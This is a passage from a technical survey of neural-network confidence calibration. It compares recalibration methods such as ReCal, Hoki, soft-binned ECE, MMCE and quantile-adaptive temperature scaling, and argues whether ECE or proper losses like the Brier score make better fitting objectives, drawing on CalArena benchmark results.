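They supported the grouping with measurements on an ImageNet network whose overall ECE was 0.020. When they zoomed the images out to half size, the ECE was 0.044 for the 2,272 images whose prediction changed and whose confidence rose, and 0.016 for the 10,540 images where neither happened. Part of this difference comes from group size, because noise raises the estimated ECE more in small groups. With 15 equally full bins and an average p(1 − p) of 0.12, perfectly calibrated groups of these sizes would have ECEs of about 0.022 and 0.010. The rest suggests that the groups needed different corrections.

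The table gives some of the 2020 results, with the 20 zoom-out factors from step 1. Jang and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of labels, but the table gives the scores without that division.

| Network and data | ECE: original → temperature scaling → ReCal | Brier score: original → temperature scaling → ReCal |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161, ImageNet | 0.056 → 0.020 → 0.013 | 0.323 → 0.319 → 0.318 |
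| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.049 → 0.020 → 0.014 | 0.305 → 0.302 → 0.302 |
| DenseNet40, CIFAR-100 | 0.173 → 0.015 → 0.015 | 0.486 → 0.433 → 0.430 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 → 0.021 → 0.019 | 0.758 → 0.759 → 0.756 |
| DenseNet40, CIFAR-10 | 0.052 → 0.007 → 0.010 | 0.136 → 0.123 → 0.122 |

Recalibration can raise ECE. All the methods in the comparison did so for LeNet5 on CIFAR-100, probably because there was little to correct. If p(1 − p) averages 0.16, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of about 0.012 on 10,000 test images.

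ReCal had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on seven of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and a lower Brier score on 11, with a tie on the last. Its advantage was therefore more consistent on the Brier score, a secondary measure, than on ECE, which it was meant to minimise. This would make sense if the four groups separated inputs with different true confidence, since that lowers the grouping loss, which is part of the Brier score but not of ECE. However, the improvements in the Brier score were small.

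ReCal was also slow. It took 14 hours for DenseNet161 on ImageNet, compared with 14 minutes for temperature scaling.

Jang and colleagues said their goal was to reduce the worst-case error, but they never measured it. They could not have measured the worst pointwise error, but they could have reported the maximum calibration error (MCE) from the bins they already had. We therefore don't know whether ReCal reduced the largest errors.

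### Hoki

The same three researchers and Radoslav Ivanov then developed Hoki (Jang et al., 2021). Their formal problem is to find, among all functions that assign a confidence to an input, the one with the lowest ECE on the calibration set.

Hoki adds random noise to an image's logits 1,000 times and records γ, the share of noisy copies that keep the original prediction. A prediction that survives most of the noise is more likely to be right. At the start, every image receives the same confidence, the network's accuracy on the calibration set. Each round then has three steps:

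1. Sort the images into bins by their current confidence.
2. In each bin, compute two accuracies of the original predictions: α, over all noisy copies that kept the prediction, and β, over all copies that changed it.
3. Give each image the new confidence β + (α − β)γ.

For DenseNet161 on ImageNet, with all images in one bin, α was 0.85 and β was 0.52. If the prediction for an image stayed the same in 90 per cent of the copies, its confidence would be 0.52 + 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.82.

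The average of the new confidences in a bin equals the bin's accuracy, because every noisy copy either keeps the prediction or changes it. Once images stop moving between bins, the ECE on the calibration set is zero for those bins. Hoki reaches this minimum without a search or gradients.

However, many functions have an ECE of zero on the calibration set, including one that gives every input a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, so ECE cannot be used to choose between them. Jang and colleagues therefore chose the noise setting that gave the resulting confidences the largest standard deviation.

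Hoki had the lowest test ECE on 8 of 15 combinations of network and dataset, including all four ImageNet networks. For DenseNet161, its ECE was 0.004, compared with 0.013 for ReCal and 0.020 for temperature scaling. Hoki took 38 seconds on this network, compared with 14 hours for ReCal.

Some of these values are suspiciously low. If a perfectly calibrated network spread its predictions for 25,000 images evenly over 15 bins, noise alone would give it an ECE of about 0.008. Hoki's ECE for MobileNetV2 was 0.001, which suggests that most of the network's confidences were in a few bins. Jang and colleagues noticed an apparent trade-off between a low ECE and widely spread confidence, but left it for later work.

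They also derived a limit on how far the binned ECE can exceed the ECE measured on a test set. With 15 bins, 25,000 images and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit is 0.28, which is far too loose to support differences of 0.01. The proof also mistakenly uses the largest failure probability of any bin instead of the sum over all bins. Correcting this raises the limit to 0.36.

### Soft bins

Gradient descent can fit maps with many parameters, but it needs an objective that changes smoothly. Ordinary binning assigns each prediction entirely to one bin. A small change in confidence shifts that bin's mean, but ECE jumps when a prediction crosses a boundary. Gradient descent on ordinary binned ECE is therefore possible but unreliable. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) used it to fit a matrix recalibration map, found that it destabilised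 training, and had to add further regularisation.

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, instead let each prediction belong partly to several bins. If bin j has its centre at ξⱼ, the share of a prediction with confidence p that belongs to it is

uⱼ(p) = exp(−(p − ξⱼ)² / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(−(p − ξₖ)² / τ),

where τ controls how much the bins overlap. With 15 bins and τ = 0.0001, a prediction with confidence 0.93 belongs 99 per cent to the bin centred at 0.90 and 1 per cent to the next one up. With τ = 0.01, the shares are 41 and 39 per cent, and most of the rest goes to the bin centred at 0.83.

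The calculation then follows the usual formula, with these shares as weights. Let yᵢ be 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The size of bin j is Sⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ), its accuracy is Aⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ)yᵢ / Sⱼ, and its mean confidence is Cⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼ(pᵢ)pᵢ / Sⱼ. For n predictions,

soft-binned ECE = Σⱼ (Sⱼ / n) |Aⱼ − Cⱼ|.

As τ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary estimated ECE. A larger τ makes the objective smoother but also lets errors of opposite sign cancel over a wider range of confidence, much as wider bins do.

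For post-hoc recalibration, Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised soft-binned ECE. They report that this consistently gave lower calibration error than fitting the temperature with log loss, across datasets, training losses and measures of calibration. The difference was largest on corrupted images unlike those in the calibration set.

"Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks" added soft calibration terms to the training loss. On CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE by 82 per cent compared with training on log loss alone, and by 70 per cent compared with log loss followed by recalibration. Accuracy fell by 0.7 per cent in relative terms. The term that reduced ECE most rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. It lowered ECE more than soft-binned ECE did, although soft-binned ECE is the closest approximation to ECE.

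*Meta-Calibration* (2021) argues that soft-binned ECE is inaccurate in the outermost bins and proposes a version that also makes accuracy differentiable. Differentiable accuracy can help during training, when the predicted classes may change, but it makes no difference to temperature scaling, which never changes them. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses 15 soft bins and replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve, because the absolute value has a corner at zero.

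### MMCE and other kernel measures

Another way to get a smooth objective is to compare predictions in pairs, without bins. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, introduced the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). For m predictions with residuals yᵢ − pᵢ, its square is

MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ),

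where k(pᵢ, pⱼ) = exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ| / 0.4). The weight k is 1 for predictions with equal confidence and falls as their confidences move apart. If the classifier is overconfident at some level, the residuals there are negative on average, so the product of two different residuals is positive on average and MMCE rises.

MMCE resembles rankECE but also includes the square of each residual, as a squared bin gap does. For the four predictions in the rankECE example, MMCE² is 0.218, and these squares account for almost half of it. Their share is smaller in larger batches, and Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues used batches of 128 in most of their experiments.

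With unlimited data, MMCE is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated, and it never exceeds the population ECE. It can be much lower because the kernel is wide. The kernel gives a pair of predictions with confidence 0.6 and 0.9 a weight of 0.47, so opposite errors at these two levels partly cancel. Opposite errors at closer levels cancel more. Minimising MMCE therefore mainly corrects errors that extend over a broad range of confidence, such as general overconfidence.

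Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues trained networks on log loss plus a multiple of MMCE. The table compares this with training on log loss alone, before and after temperature scaling.

| Data and network | ECE, log loss | ECE, log loss + temperature | ECE, with MMCE | ECE, with MMCE + temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 4.6% | 1.21% | 1.1% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 32 | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
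| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 16.5% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| SST, Tree LSTM | 7.4% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 3.6% |

After temperature scaling, the two CIFAR-10 networks had almost the same ECE, but the one trained on log loss gave a confidence above 0.99 to 40 per cent of the test images, and the one trained with MMCE to 68 per cent. Each was more than 99.5 per cent accurate on those images. Someone who acts only on such predictions could therefore use the MMCE network far more often, a difference that ECE does not measure.

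Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues also fitted the temperature with MMCE instead of log loss, and found similar reductions in ECE. Karandikar and colleagues found a consistent advantage for their own calibration objective. The two results are compatible because the objectives and experiments differed. Together they suggest that changing the loss does not always matter much when a map has one parameter.

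A smooth objective does not always reduce ECE. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues also tried a penalty based on a kernel estimate of the level accuracy c(p). On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet 50, ECE was 4.9 per cent with this penalty, 4.3 per cent with log loss alone and 1.2 per cent with MMCE. They suspected that the penalty's gradient was hard to follow because the kernel appears in a denominator. *ESD* (2023) objects more generally that MMCE and soft-binned ECE both add settings that need tuning.

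### Quantile-adaptive temperature scaling

A recent method uses ECE as motivation but log loss for fitting. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, start from the observation that overconfidence varies with confidence, so one temperature cannot correct it everywhere. Their temperature depends on q(x), the share of calibration inputs whose confidence is at most that of x:

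T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b,

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the calibration set. If a = 1 and b = 1, a prediction at the 10th percentile of confidence has a temperature of 1.9, and one at the 90th percentile has 1.1. Because a is positive, the method always applies higher temperatures to less confident predictions. It would not solve the problem in the earlier temperature example, where only the most confident predictions needed lowering.

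Chakraborty and colleagues rewrite ECE as an average over percentiles instead of confidence values, which they acknowledge leaves its value unchanged. A large error at a rare confidence value therefore still contributes little, although they present the new form as a way to keep common confidence values from dominating.

They also call direct optimisation of ECE infeasible because the binned form is not differentiable. That claim is too strong for a map with two parameters, since one could search a grid or use soft bins, so they did not have to use log loss.

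They measured ECE with 15 bins. Some of the results, in per cent, are:

| Network and test data | Original | Temperature scaling | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.71 | 2.26 | 1.58 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.62 | 5.32 | 2.56 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 with the most severe corruptions | 32.96 | 29.27 | 9.89 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 with extreme class imbalance | 48.64 | 44.27 | 5.06 |
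| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 5.81 | 5.42 | 3.80 |

The results for temperature scaling are weak compared with those in other papers. On CIFAR-100, for example, Jang and colleagues used it to lower the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 14.2 to 0.9 per cent. The ECE of 44 per cent that temperature scaling leaves under extreme class imbalance is stranger. With a close to zero, the quantile-adaptive method is ordinary temperature scaling, and both methods fit their parameters using log loss. One would not expect temperature scaling to leave so high an ECE if the calibration and test images came from the same distribution. The two distributions may therefore have differed, in which case the comparison measures robustness to that difference as much as the quality of the recalibration map.

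More flexible temperature functions did not help much. Replacing the straight line with a piecewise linear function of up to ten segments lowered the ECE of the ViT-B network on ordinary CIFAR-100 from 2.26 to 2.24 per cent at best, and raised it on imbalanced and corrupted data.

The comparison also includes a language model, BERT, which assigned texts from 20 Newsgroups to one of 20 topics. Because the list of labels was fixed, ECE could be calculated as it is for images. Temperature scaling removed 7 per cent of BERT's ECE. The quantile-adaptive method removed 35 per cent, reducing ECE to 3.80 per cent, and left accuracy unchanged at 84.9 per cent. The next best method, which clips the network's internal features, had an ECE of 4.12 per cent and an accuracy of 84.7 per cent. The table gives one figure per method with no margin of error, so the difference in ECE between these two methods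 may be due to chance.

Temperature scaling also helped little in the 2018 experiment on the same collection of texts, where it lowered a convolutional network's ECE from 16.5 to 15.8 per cent. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues found that the scaling had made the overconfident network underconfident. They had fitted the temperature with log loss on only 900 documents.

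## Arguments for and against ECE as the objective

Minimising ECE and minimising log loss have both produced well-calibrated classifiers, so a few successful tests do not show which objective is better. The arguments are about which calibration maps score best under each objective when data are limited and no available map is exactly right.

### Labels and readable units

Jang and colleagues chose ECE mainly because it needs only class labels. This requirement rules out the worst pointwise error as an objective, but it is not a reason to prefer ECE to log loss or the Brier score, which also need only labels.

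Both are also easier to estimate than ECE. The average Brier score on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of its expected value for every distribution, without bins or smoothness assumptions. If we score confidence as a forecast of whether the prediction is right, each squared difference lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average over 10,000 held-out predictions is within 0.014 of its expected value with 95 per cent probability. No estimator of the population ECE has such a guarantee when confidence varies continuously.

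ECE is easier to interpret than the Brier score. An ECE of 0.02 means that confidence differs from the accuracy at that confidence level by 2 percentage points on average. A Brier score of 0.12 can't be read this way, since most of it may be uncertainty that no recalibration could remove. This is a good reason to report ECE but not to minimise it, because a fitting objective doesn't have to be easy to interpret.

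### Targeting calibration directly

A better argument for ECE is that it measures only calibration, which is what recalibration is meant to improve. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) point out in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that minimising a proper loss over all predictors means recovering the true probabilities, which is more than calibration requires. If the available recalibration maps are too simple to recover those probabilities, the map with the lowest proper loss may have a higher calibration error than another in the same family.

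*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single number x as the input. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The label is certain outside the overlap, and both labels are equally likely inside it. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss, gives label 1 a probability of about 0.81 just below x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. Its ECE is about 0.12. A flat curve that always gives 0.5 belongs to the same family and has an ECE of 0.

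So minimising a proper loss can select a miscalibrated model even when the family contains a calibrated one. But few people would prefer the calibrated model here, a flat curve that is right half the time and has a log loss of 0.69, to the logistic regression, which is right 75 per cent of the time and has a log loss of 0.42. The miscalibration comes from restricting the fit to S-shaped curves. A second map that turns the fitted probabilities into 0, 0.5 or 1 would lower the ECE to 0 and the log loss to 0.35.

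In recalibration, much of the apparent conflict between ECE and proper losses comes from comparing ECE with log loss rather than the Brier score. A one-to-one map of the confidence changes only the squared-ECE part of the Brier score, so among such maps, the map with the lowest expected Brier score also has the lowest squared population ECE.

In the earlier example, minimising ECE left T at 1, minimising log loss gave 1.73, and minimising the Brier score gave about 1.08. Most of the difference between 1 and 1.73 therefore comes from log loss's heavy penalty on confident mistakes, and very little comes from the Brier score being proper when ECE is not. When the map is one-to-one, minimising the Brier score targets calibration without having to estimate ECE during fitting.

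### Constant confidence

A classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has a population ECE of 0. Jang and colleagues list this among the limitations of Hoki and say that such a solution "defeats the purpose" of calibrating.

Chidambaram and Ge tested the trick of giving every prediction the same confidence, using a vision transformer (a type of image network) on ImageNet. They set that confidence to the model's accuracy on 10,000 calibration images and evaluated the result on 40,000 others.

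| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.6535 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.5683 | 0.2195 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.0453 | infinite | 0.2413 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.0506 | infinite | 0.2717 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.4466 | 0.2751 |

The constant beats every real method when judged by ECE and accuracy, the two numbers that many papers report. A better estimator of ECE would not help, since smooth ECE was also 0.0018. The problem is visible in both log loss and the Brier score.

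However, log loss exaggerates how poor a constant confidence is. To compute it, Chidambaram and Ge had to give the other 999 labels some probability, so they divided the remainder equally among them. This equal division accounts for about 1.03 of the constant's log loss of 1.45. If we score only whether each prediction is right, a constant confidence of 0.85 has a log loss of 0.42. The constant is still a poor choice, because merging all confidence values into one raises the grouping loss.

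Defenders of ECE can reply that recalibration usually leaves accuracy unchanged, as Jang and colleagues required, and that this limits trivial solutions. Many methods do leave accuracy unchanged, but so does giving every prediction the same constant confidence, because the classifier still predicts the same labels.

A tighter restriction on the map can rule out the constant. Temperature scaling cannot produce the constant, because as T grows every confidence approaches 1 divided by the number of labels, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. Requiring the map to be one-to-one also works, but only if we minimise the population ECE. Suppose half the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time and the other half 75 per cent, and a one-to-one map gives them confidences of 0.851 and 0.849. The population ECE is 0.10, but with 15 equal-width bins both confidences fall in the same bin and the binned ECE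 is 0. Platt scaling with a very small slope can produce such a map.

Testing on held-out data doesn't expose a model that assigns every prediction the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, because this constant also achieves low ECE on new data from the same distribution. Reporting a proper loss alongside ECE does expose it, and Chidambaram and Ge recommend always doing so. They list several influential papers that reported only accuracy and calibration measures, though they don't dispute those papers' findings. They also note that measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions could detect the constant.

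### Zero ECE on the calibration set

Histogram binning sets the confidence in each bin to the bin's accuracy on the calibration set, so its ECE on that set is 0 even if each bin contains only a few predictions.

If 1,000 calibration predictions are each right with probability 0.8, sorting them into ten bins of 100 gives new confidences that are off by about 0.03 on average. With one prediction in each bin, every new confidence is 1 or 0. Inputs given either confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, so the population ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The ECE on the calibration set is 0 in both cases.

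Using a proper loss, such as the Brier score, on the same data only partly solves the problem. With one prediction per bin, the Brier score on the calibration set is also 0, because each prediction equals its own outcome. But the Brier score falls gradually as the number of bins grows. With ten bins, it averages 0.1584 on the calibration set, just below the 0.16 that the true confidence would get, whereas ECE is already at its minimum.

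*h-calibration* explains that a proper loss compares every predicted probability with its own outcome, while a binned objective compares only the averages in each bin. If eight of ten predictions in a bin are right, the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0 when all ten have confidence 0.8, but also when any five have 0.75 and the other five 0.85. Many different assignments of confidence therefore have a binned ECE of 0, and some have large errors with different bins. The paper treats this as overfitting to the bins, and considers it a more basic defect than the difficulty of minimising ordinary binned ECE by gradient descent.

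Using held-out data addresses most of this objection, because the 0.32 is visible there. Restricting the map also helps, since a single temperature can rarely bring 15 gaps to zero at once. Held-out data do not help to choose between assignments that differ only within the evaluation bins.

### When the true confidence scores worse

The true confidence η(x) has a population ECE of 0, the lowest possible value, but so do many other confidences. The population ECE is therefore at best a proper loss, not a strictly proper one. Minimising it gives no reason to prefer the true confidence to one that is calibrated but uninformative, such as the constant 0.8 that the earlier email filter gives to every message.

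The estimated ECE is a worse objective, because reporting the true confidences can give a strictly higher estimated ECE than reporting other values. Suppose a test set has 50 predictions with a true confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a true confidence of 0.7, and the two groups fall in separate bins.

| Confidence given | Expected estimated ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.7, the true confidence | 0.043 | 0.15 |
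| 0.8 for every prediction | 0.031 | 0.16 |

Reporting the same vague confidence for all 100 predictions puts them in one bin, which reduces the noise and so gives a lower ECE on average. A forecaster who knew the true confidence of each prediction would therefore usually get a better score by not reporting it. Glenn Brier designed his score to prevent this.

More test data reduce this advantage but do not remove the tie. The tie does little harm when someone is choosing among one-to-one maps of a single classifier's confidence, because such maps preserve the differences between inputs. It matters when the choice is between networks, ways of grouping inputs, or maps that merge confidence values. In those cases, the choice should be based on a proper loss, with ECE used to describe the selected option.

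### Selecting by a noisy score

Choosing the map with the lowest estimated ECE from many candidates partly selects for favourable noise. Suppose ten maps all have a true ECE of 0.02, and noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.003. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the ten estimates would average about 0.015. Estimates made on the same images share much of their noise, so the bias is usually smaller.

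Measuring the selected method again on fresh data removes the false improvement from the report but does not improve the choice itself. Chance affects the selection less in a search over a single temperature than in a comparison of dozens of flexible methods. Switching to a proper loss does not fully solve the problem, because estimates of it are noisy too.

The bias of estimated ECE also depends on the calibration map. Roelofs and colleagues found that choosing a map by estimated ECE did no better than chance for ten networks. With fixed bins, a larger test set reduces the noise, but the binning still hides more error for some maps than for others. The average of a proper loss on held-out data has no such bias.

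### The loss that recalibration can remove

The main alternative is to minimise a proper loss over the maps. Its justification is the identity behind V-ECE, which Berta and colleagues state for any proper loss ℓ. If Z is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, then

calibration error = E[ℓ(p, Z)] − min_g E[ℓ(g(p), Z)],

where the minimum runs over all maps g of the confidence. Calibration error is therefore the loss that the best recalibration would remove.

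For the Brier score, the result is the squared ECE. For log loss, it is the average of

c ln(c / p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c) / (1 − p)),

where c stands for c(p). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts errors near certainty more heavily. If predictions with confidence 0.90 are right 70 per cent of the time, recalibration can lower their Brier score by 0.04 and their log loss by 0.15. If predictions with confidence 0.99 are right 79 per cent of the time, the gap is again 0.20 and the Brier score again falls by 0.04, but log loss falls by 0.46. Someone who worries about confident mistakes has a reason here to prefer log loss to both the Brier score and ECE.

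The first term of the identity does not depend on g, so when a recalibration map lowers a proper loss, the reduction equals the calibration error removed minus any information the map destroys by merging values. A proper loss also controls ECE, because a level error of size d adds at least d² to the Brier score and at least 2d² to the log loss. If no map could lower the Brier score by more than 0.0004, or the log loss by more than 0.0008, the population ECE is at most 0.02.

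### When a near-minimal loss implies calibration

Błasiok and colleagues start from the fact that, for a strictly proper loss, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output lowers the expected loss. Such a classifier's loss can still be far above the lowest that any classifier could achieve. In practice nobody can try every function, so it matters which ones are enough to check calibration.

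They then allow only gentle maps, which change p to p + u(p), where the adjustment u(p) never changes faster than p itself. Let G be the largest fall in Brier score that such a map can achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, the largest average of (Z − p) × w(p) over weights w(p) between −1 and 1 that also change no faster than p. Their main theorem is

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

The left-hand inequality gives the guarantee, and its proof takes two steps:

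1. Take the weights w that achieve S, and move every confidence from p to p + S × w(p).
2. Expanding the square shows that the Brier score falls by 2S² − S² × E[w²]. The weights never exceed 1 in size, so this is at least S². Any confidence that has moved outside the range from 0 to 1 can go back to the nearest end, which only lowers the score further.

If no gentle map can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error S is at most 0.01. Conversely, such maps can improve the score of a nearly calibrated classifier only slightly. A similar result holds for log loss, with maps that adjust the logit by at most 4 in either direction. If these maps cannot lower log loss by more than G, then S is at most √(G/2).

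Minimising log loss over temperatures guarantees little because temperature maps are only a small subset of the gentle maps. In the earlier example, the temperature of 1.73 had the lowest log loss but left both groups of images miscalibrated. A second gentle map could correct both and lower the Brier score by a further 0.005. The theorem suggests checking any fitted map by fitting another flexible but smooth map after it and seeing whether the loss on held-out data falls.

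Błasiok and colleagues also use the theorem to suggest, informally, why some large networks are calibrated without recalibration. A few extra layers in a deep network can compute a gentle map, so training should already have found any improvement such a map would give. However, the theorem's condition concerns the loss on new data. Older image networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, and their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on other images.

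The guarantee covers smooth calibration error, not ECE. The classifier that gives probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 has an ECE of 0.499, but no gentle map can improve its Brier score by more than about 0.001. Leaving ECE out of the guarantee is therefore not a drawback if one regards the jump in ECE as a flaw of the measure.

### CalArena: judging the same methods by both scores

The choice between ECE and a proper loss would matter little if the same recalibration maps nearly always scored best on both. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this. It collects the predictions of trained classifiers from 1,791 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. Most of the datasets are tabular, and the rest are images. The study fits 19 recalibration methods for binary classification and 19 for multiclass classification on held-out predictions, then evaluates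 each on a separate test set. On ImageNet it includes only nine, because the others were too slow to run.

One paper ranks calibration methods by how much each one lowers the Brier score, which penalises a calibration map for any information it destroys. It reports ECE with 15 bins only as a diagnostic, because ECE ignores this loss of information and favours methods that use bins themselves.

The main leaderboards rank methods by win rate, the share of competitors that a method beats, averaged over experiments. With two labels, the leaders were quadratic scaling (Platt scaling with a squared term), Platt scaling of the logits, and beta calibration, which treats the logarithms of p and 1 − p separately. With more labels, structured matrix scaling came first. It has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but penalties keep them small. The team that built the benchmark also developed quadratic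 scaling and structured matrix scaling, and had earlier evaluated recalibration methods on some of the same tabular predictions. The conclusion that smooth maps beat binned ones does not depend on those two methods, since beta calibration and smooth spline curves did nearly as well.

*CalArena* also gives each method's average improvement in Brier score and in ECE. The last column below is the rank correlation between the two resulting rankings, with the uncorrected classifier included as a method. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

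| Data | Experiments | Best by Brier score | Best by ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, older models, two labels | 832 | Quadratic scaling | Histogram binning, equal-mass | −0.35 |
| Tables, newer models, two labels | 314 | Quadratic scaling | Scaling-binning | −0.12 |
| Images, two labels | 13 | Venn–Abers | Bayesian binning into quantiles | 0.19 |
| Tables, older models, more labels | 520 | CatBoost | Bayesian binning into quantiles | 0.48 |
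| Tables, newer models, more labels | 84 | Spline | CatBoost | 0.23 |
| Images, more labels | 20 | Structured matrix scaling | Structured matrix scaling | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.77 |

(Venn–Abers combines two isotonic regressions, CatBoost is a form of gradient boosting, and ensemble temperature scaling averages the scaled probabilities with the original and equal ones.)

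ECE and the Brier score rank methods similarly on images with many labels, where the classifiers were badly calibrated and good methods lowered ECE by more than 0.08. Their rankings differ on two-label tables, where there was little to correct. The best average improvement in Brier score for the older models there was 0.0036, with a margin of error of 0.0039, so many differences between neighbouring ranks are not meaningful. The disagreement about equal-mass histogram binning is harder to dismiss, because this method lowered ECE the most, by 0.024, but came last on the Brier score, which it made worse by 0.0044.

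Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points in that case, so a reader who saw only ECE and accuracy would have thought histogram binning was the best method. The damage was obvious on ImageNet, where Berta and colleagues applied histogram binning to each of the 1,000 labels separately. This lowered top-label ECE by 0.028, but it also lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points.

If the earlier argument about one-to-one maps is right, the two scores should agree better when we leave out methods that merge values. Six of the two-label methods fit smooth curves with few parameters: temperature scaling and its ensemble version, two forms of Platt scaling, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. Among these, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.83 for the older tabular models and 0.94 for the newer ones, compared with −0.35 and −0.12 for all methods.

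The 13 image experiments are an exception, with a correlation of −0.09. In these experiments, Platt scaling of the raw probabilities, instead of the logits, ranked third of all methods on ECE but 16th on the Brier score. It squeezes very confident predictions into a narrow range, where a single bin may hide the remaining errors.

*CalArena* compares scores as ways to judge calibration methods, not as objectives for fitting them. It includes no method that searches for the temperature with the lowest ECE or minimises soft-binned ECE, so it cannot show that such methods do worse. For more than two labels, it compares a Brier score computed from every label's probability with an ECE computed from only the top label's, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two scores.

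### Objections to proper losses

A proper loss depends on both calibration and the difficulty of the task, so its value alone does not show how well calibrated a classifier is. A network with a Brier score of 0.30 on hard images may be better calibrated than one with 0.10 on easy images. This is a fair objection to using proper losses to compare calibration across datasets, but it is a weak one for recalibration, where every candidate map is applied to the same classifier's outputs and only differences in loss matter.

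*h-calibration* argues that the guarantee behind proper losses applies only at their exact minimum, which nobody reaches with finite data. It says that in practice these losses overfit, causing calibration error that can be neither measured nor controlled. The paper cites many studies in which networks trained on a proper loss were miscalibrated.

Most of those studies are about training whole networks, which have millions of parameters and can memorise their training data. Fitting a small map on separate data is a different problem, and log loss has often worked well for it. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues also weakens the claim that the calibration error is uncontrollable, since it bounds the smooth calibration error in terms of an amount of loss that one can try to remove.

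Overfitting does occur when the map has too many parameters. On the 20 image experiments in *CalArena* with more than two labels, matrix scaling raised the Brier score on test images by 0.10 and ECE by 0.04, although it had minimised log loss on the calibration set. Structured matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters but adds suitable penalties, lowered the Brier score by 0.05 and ECE by 0.09. Adding penalties therefore remedied the overfitting without replacing the proper loss. *h-calibration* rejects binned ECE as an objective for the reasons given earlier and proposes its own.

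With more than two labels, log loss and the Brier score also measure the quality of probabilities that a user may not need. If only the confidence in the predicted label matters, fitting a calibration map with few parameters to these losses may make that confidence less accurate while improving the other probabilities. Top-label ECE avoids this problem, but so does a proper loss applied only to whether the prediction is right.

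Choosing a proper loss is also difficult. The average log loss becomes infinite if the classifier gave probability 0 to even one outcome that occurred, so *CalArena* prefers the Brier score. On its two-label tables with older models, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.0023 but raised log loss by 0.16. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. Choosing ECE also involves a judgement about that harm, because ECE counts an error of 0.05 equally at confidence 0.60 and at 0.99.
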